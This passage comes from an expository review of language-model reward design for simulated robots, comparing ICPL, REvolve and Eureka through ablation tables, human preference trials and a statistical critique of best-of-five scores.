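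Yu and colleagues count this way to compare ICPL with older methods, which train a neural network to predict people's choices and use it as the reward. On ShadowHand, the robot hand that turns an object, the best of these methods reached 0.32 consecutive successes with 15,000 simulated comparisons, while ICPL reached 13.23 with 49. They conclude that ICPL reduces human effort by a factor of at least 30.

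Much of ICPL's advantage over the older methods comes from what GPT-4 can do before anyone chooses between videos. GPT-4 starts with a task description and the simulator's code, which the older methods' neural networks don't have. When it wrote 30 reward functions per run with no feedback, the best run scored 9.48 on ShadowHand. On every task, these unrevised functions at least roughly matched the best of the older methods.

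### When F does the choosing

Most of the experiments simulated the human choices, so no person watched any videos. The system labelled the reward function with the highest $F$ as the good example and the one with the lowest $F$ as the bad one, as a person would if they never made mistakes and cared only about $F$.

Eureka also picks its winner by $F$, so comparing it with this version of ICPL tests the two critiques and not the selection. Yu and colleagues limited Eureka to six working candidates per round to match ICPL. The table gives the best of five runs, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets, and includes two of the ablations. It leaves out two balancing tasks on which every version got the maximum score.

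| Task | Eureka | ICPL | ICPL without the reward trace | ICPL with only the winner's code and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10.86 (0.85) | 12.04 (1.69) | 10.50 (0.45) | 11.97 (0.71) |
| ShadowHand | 11.53 (1.38) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.77 (2.30) | 13.66 (1.83) |
| Humanoid | 9.06 (0.83) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.34 (0.60) | 8.21 (2.88) |
| AllegroHand (a second robot hand) | 25.25 (9.58) | 25.03 (3.72) | 25.64 (9.46) | 25.39 (3.42) |
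| Drawer | 1.00 (0.23) | 1.00 (0.24) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.06) |
| Quadcopter | −0.023 (0.07) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.034 (0.05) | −0.014 (0.03) |
| ANYmal (a four-legged robot) | −0.003 (0.38) | −0.007 (0.35) | −0.387 (0.26) | −0.014 (0.42) |

ICPL and Eureka did about equally well. ICPL has sizable leads on Ant and ShadowHand, but these compare each method's best of five runs, which tends to be higher when scores vary more. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. On that assumption, the average Ant run scored about 10.1 with ICPL and 9.9 with Eureka, so nearly the whole lead could come from ICPL's wider spread. On ShadowHand, the estimated means are 11.0 and 9.9, a difference of 1.1 with a standard error of about 1.0. The gaps on the humanoid and AllegroHand are far smaller than the spreads, so they aren't evidence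 that either method is better.

The best run's score also hides failures. ANYmal has to follow commands to move and turn, and its score is the negative of its error, so it can't exceed zero. With a best run of −0.007 and a standard deviation of 0.35, at least one of ICPL's five runs must have scored about −0.64 or worse, which is close to the best older method's −0.73.

### Removing the history

Yu and colleagues take their results without the reward trace as evidence that the trace helps. The full version did better on five of the seven tasks, tied on the drawer task and did slightly worse on AllegroHand. If they are right, training statistics are useful even when the language model never receives $F$.

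This ablation is narrower than Eureka's, however. It removes the component values of earlier winners, but the prompt still lists those of the current good and bad examples. Every version of ICPL with feedback includes some component values, so the experiment tests whether a longer record of them helps, not whether including them helps at all.

Even that evidence is weak, because removing more information often raised the scores again. Removing the descriptions of code changes along with the trace raised ANYmal's score from −0.387 to −0.009 and the humanoid's from 8.34 to 9.42. Removing the bad example as well gave 11.97 on Ant and 13.66 on ShadowHand, about the same as the full version. Perhaps the descriptions mislead GPT-4 when the matching numbers are missing, but variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

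In the version in the last column, GPT-4 receives the winner's code and component values but not $F$, though $F$ still determines the winner. This is nearly the reverse of the ablation by Ma and colleagues, who kept $F$ in the feedback and removed the component values. On most tasks, the version without $F$ in the feedback did about as well as Eureka, so leaving $F$ out of the feedback seems to do little harm as long as the selection uses it.

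The drawer task is the exception, because none of the five runs produced an arm that opened the drawer reliably. The best run scored 0.51 and the standard deviation was 0.06, which puts all five between about 0.34 and 0.51. Even 30 unrevised attempts produced a near-perfect policy in the best of five runs. Building on a mediocre winner, with no bad example for contrast, may have kept GPT-4 from trying a different design. The standard deviations show that every other version also had at least one poor run on this task, so the five bad runs could be partly bad luck.

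### When people do the choosing

Five volunteers then replaced $F$ on five tasks. They compared the videos with the task description without knowing the scores. Yu and colleagues left out the balancing tasks and the drawer task because GPT-4 could solve those without feedback.

| Task | No feedback | F choosing | People choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
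| Ant | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
| Humanoid | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| ShadowHand | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

On every task, the best run was better when people chose between videos than when there was no feedback, but Yu and colleagues claim an improvement on only three. They are right to be cautious, because the leads on the humanoid, AllegroHand and quadcopter tasks are tiny compared with the variation between runs. The humanoid's lead is 0.09 against a spread of 1.63, and AllegroHand's is 0.26 against 7.91.

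The smaller spread between runs when people chose may be the more encouraging result. By the same bell-curve rule, the typical run improved from about 6.6 to 10.7 on Ant, from 6.4 to 7.8 on the humanoid, and from 6.6 to 9.7 on ShadowHand. These are rough estimates from five runs each, but they suggest that the choices helped the typical run more than the best one.

The people had some disadvantages in this comparison. Their score is the $F$ of the video they picked, whereas the other two columns report the highest $F$ of any candidate. They also watched the policy at the end of training, but the score comes from the best checkpoint. Some volunteers considered the humanoid's posture as well as its speed, and choosing good posture over a little more speed would count as an error because $F$ is the only measure.

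Some of the improvement with volunteers could also come from a newer model. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4o with the volunteers and an older GPT-4 in the simulated experiments, and the figures in the column without feedback come from those experiments. If the model had been the same, the last two columns would be a good test of selection, because the prompt has the same form in both and only the chooser would differ.

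In one published run, the six humanoids in the first round scored 0.59, 2.74, 4.52, 0.19, 2.52 and 5.94. The volunteer ruled out the two worst, which mostly spun on the spot, and correctly judged that two others were slower than the remaining pair. Those two ran in slightly different directions, which made their speeds hard to compare, and the volunteer chose the one that scored 4.52 over the one that scored 5.94. In the fourth round, the volunteer again passed over the best candidate, choosing 6.36 over 6.81. The run still improved despite these choices of good but not the best candidates, and the winner of the final round scored 6.98, though that is well below the 8.39 in the table.

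The same run shows what choosing between videos can't correct. GPT-4o's reward function included penalties for force, for extreme joint angles and for large actions, each written as

$$-0.01\,e^{-x/T}$$

where $x$ is the total force, angle or action. The sign is wrong. The exponential is largest when $x$ is small, so the code penalises gentle movement. In the second round, GPT-4o lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.1 with the comment that this would make the terms more significant, but a smaller $T$ makes them shrink faster. All five winners kept the error.

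It did no visible harm, and no viewer could have noticed it, because the three terms together subtract at most 0.06, while running at 5 metres per second earns about 93 in the final version. In effect, the function rewards speed and adds a small bonus for staying upright.

### A jump with both legs

Having people choose between videos should help most when nobody can write a good $F$. Yu and colleagues therefore made up a task, "to make humanoid jump like a real human", and ran it for six rounds.

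Many of the resulting policies used what Yu and colleagues call a leg-lift jump. The humanoid raises its centre of mass by lifting one leg, pushes off with the other, and delays lowering the raised leg to stay in the air longer. This jump passes a simple height test, but they report that the reward functions that produced it improved little in later rounds and never led to a more human-like jump.

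In the first round, the volunteer rejected the leg-lift jumps and chose a humanoid that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs but never left the ground. A score based on height would have ranked it below the others. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before it took off.

The code in this run changed surprisingly little. Every round kept the same four components and mainly adjusted their temperatures. The last version is

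$$R = e^{u/0.03} + e^{-h/0.04} + e^{-f/0.5} + e^{-j/0.02}$$

Here $u$ is how far the torso rose since the previous step (0 if it fell), $h$ is how far it moved sideways, $f$ is the force on the feet, and $j$ is the average bend in the knees and ankles. The third term is nearly zero unless $f$ is very small, so it rewards having both feet off the ground. The fourth rewards keeping the leg joints close to their neutral position.

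None of these terms requires a jump with both legs. A leg-lift jump also earns reward from the first and third terms, and the fourth discourages bending the knees, which the successful humanoid did to jump. The main change over the six rounds was to reward upward speed more. Assuming 60 steps per second, rising at 2 metres per second earned 1.4 from the first term in round one and 3.0 in round six, compared with 1.0 for standing still.

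The volunteer's preference therefore seems to have influenced the result mainly through the choice of a trained policy, and only weakly through the reward code. If so, retraining on the same code with a new random seed might produce a leg-lift jump. Yu and colleagues don't describe such a test.

Twenty other volunteers compared ICPL's jump with the best jump from unrevised reward functions, and 17 preferred ICPL's. If viewers had no preference, a vote at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about 0.3% of the time. The 95% interval for the share who prefer ICPL's jump is 62% to 97%. Every viewer compared the same two policies, as in Eureka's vote of 15 to 5.

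The alternative in this vote was quite strong in one respect, because GPT-4 wrote 36 reward functions in each of five runs and a volunteer picked the best video. Since a person also chose the loop's final video, the vote shows that five rounds of revision after the first improved on simply trying many functions. It doesn't show that human choices guided the revision better than a measure of height would have. Testing that would require running the same loop with good and bad examples chosen by height, or running Eureka with height as $F$. Yu and colleagues' remark about leg-lift jumps suggests that such a run would do badly, but they didn't put one to a vote.

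### REvolve: ratings from people's choices

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) combines human choices with short comments. It also has a version without people. GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward functions in each of seven rounds. REvolve keeps a population of good reward functions, divided into 13 groups, instead of only the best one. Half the time, GPT-4 Turbo edits one component of an existing function, and otherwise it combines components from two.

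People watch pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds, pick the better one or call a tie, and tick boxes for what was good and what needs work. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the choices into fitness scores. Every policy starts at 1500. For policies $A$ and $B$ with ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the expected result for $A$ is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}$$

and after the comparison, $A$'s rating changes by $32\,(S - E_A)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. A win between two new policies is worth 16 points. A policy rated 1600 that loses to one rated 1500 drops by about 20. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, updated one comparison at a time. A new reward function joins its group if it rates at least as high as the group's average.

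Ten people each judged 20 pairs of clips per round, for a total of 1,400 comparisons, almost 30 times as many as in ICPL. The work is still light for each person, since 20 pairs take about 12 minutes to watch if the two clips play side by side.

In one published example, the evaluators approved of a simulated car's lane keeping and speed but not its steering smoothness. GPT-4 changed the smoothness reward from $e^{-T(s/0.1)}$ to $e^{-T(s/0.1)^2}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of recent steering actions. With $T = 1$, this raises the reward for a small wobble of 0.05 from 0.61 to 0.78 and lowers the reward for a large one of 0.2 from 0.14 to 0.02. The evaluators used tick boxes to tell GPT-4 which term to edit, which ICPL's volunteers had no way of doing.

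### The same search with and without people

REvolve Auto replaces the human ratings with a hand-written $F$ and drops the comments. Hazra and colleagues also ran Eureka both ways. The tasks were driving a car through a simulated neighbourhood, running with a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. New evaluators then compared the best policies from all the versions:

| Version | Driving | Humanoid | Door |
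|---|---|---|---|
| REvolve with people | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve Auto | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with people | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka with $F$ | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward function | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

REvolve and Eureka both did better with human feedback on all three tasks, and REvolve always beat Eureka when both had the same kind of feedback. The ranking is more informative than the size of the gaps in Elo rating, because the ratings depend on how many comparisons each policy has had.

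Viewers preferred policies that other viewers had selected, which isn't surprising. More surprisingly, the human version of REvolve also did better on $F$, even though only REvolve Auto used $F$ for selection. Its best scores were 0.84 against REvolve Auto's 0.81 for driving, an average speed of 5.67 against 4.71 for the humanoid, and 0.81 against 0.64 for the door. The door scores correspond to opening it in about 183 and 302 steps.

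Hazra and colleagues suggest that $F$ gave too little information on the last two tasks, and the formulas support this. The humanoid's $F$ is its average speed if it stays up for all 1,000 steps and 0 if it falls. A humanoid that falls at step 990 gets the same score as one that falls at step 10, but anyone watching would prefer the first. The door's $F$ is also 0 for every failure, however close the hand came. People can rank failures, which is most useful early in a search, when there are few successes. For driving, $F$ gives partial credit for speed and position, and human choices helped least on that task.

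If this explanation is right, some of the benefit might not require people. An $F$ that gave partial credit for running further or turning the handle could rank failures too.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the human choices from that of the human comments, because REvolve Auto lacks both. The printed prompts for driving include the component statistics in both versions, so these are not another difference. A version in which people rate the policies but write nothing would isolate the effect of the choices. Hazra and colleagues ran each version with only two random seeds because of the computation required, so the size of any single gap is uncertain.

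People's choices didn't guarantee sensible code either. As printed, the driving function that scored 0.84 gives 0.24 to 0.48 per step for a speed inside the target range of 9 to 10.5 metres per second, and 1.76 for a speed outside it, as long as the car is going at least 4.5. The total is capped at 1, so such a car outside the range gets the maximum wherever it is on the road. The printed code may have lost a minus sign. If it hasn't, people favoured, over seven rounds of ratings, a car that was rewarded more for missing the target speed than for meeting it.

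Hazra and colleagues also used the best driving functions to train new policies in two other simulated settings. REvolve's function beat Eureka's and the expert's in both, which is some evidence against overfitting to the original setup. But in the busier setting, the car's score was probably closer to a human driver's than viewers' ratings would have been. The car lasted an average of only 135 of 1,000 steps and scored 0.68, while the human completed all 1,000 and scored 0.75.

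### Later systems without people

Researchers still use REvolve as a baseline, but usually without its human evaluators. Gao and colleagues replaced the human input with automated feedback when they compared REvolve with RF-Agent. *R^2E* (2026), which presents another automated reward-design system, does the same because it aims to remove people from the process. REvolve's scores in these comparisons therefore reflect its search method, not the value of human choices.

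*CoRe* (2026) uses a VLM instead of people to choose between videos. These choices guide the search while a language model refines the reward function. Using a VLM makes thousands of comparisons practical, but introduces the VLM errors that also affect RDA. A limited search found no experiment from 2026 that repeats ICPL or REvolve with human choosers and a current language model.

### What people can choose, and how long they wait

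People can't judge some behaviour from a video. Yu and colleagues left ANYmal out of the human trials because it follows random commands, and a viewer can't tell from the video whether it is obeying them. The two robot hands were also hard to judge because volunteers couldn't measure how far the object was from its target orientation. They watched how often the target changed instead. In effect, they were counting successes, which $F$ does more accurately.

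A person can also choose only from the behaviour shown in the videos. If one reward function in ten leads to something like a two-legged jump, the chance of seeing at least one such jump is 47% with six reward functions and 81% with 16. Yu and colleagues found that results depended on the variety of the first reward functions, which the language model alone supplies. In a written comment, a person can ask for something that none of the videos shows.

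Only seven volunteers, all students aged 19 to 30, chose between videos in the ICPL trials. Five worked on the benchmark tasks and two on the jump. The published account doesn't make clear whether each of the five worked on one task five times or on every task once. If each worked on only one task, each task's result depends on one person's judgement.

As with written comments, people spend far more time waiting for training than judging its results. A simulated run of ICPL on the humanoid took 16.4 hours, while runs with volunteers took two to three days. In REvolve, a round of driving took about 50 hours on 16 GPUs, or about two weeks for all seven rounds. Yu and colleagues propose training one policy continuously while the reward function changes, which would shorten the wait between choices. But the video would show a policy shaped by every earlier reward function as well as the current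 one, so it would be harder to attribute a viewer's choice to the latest one.
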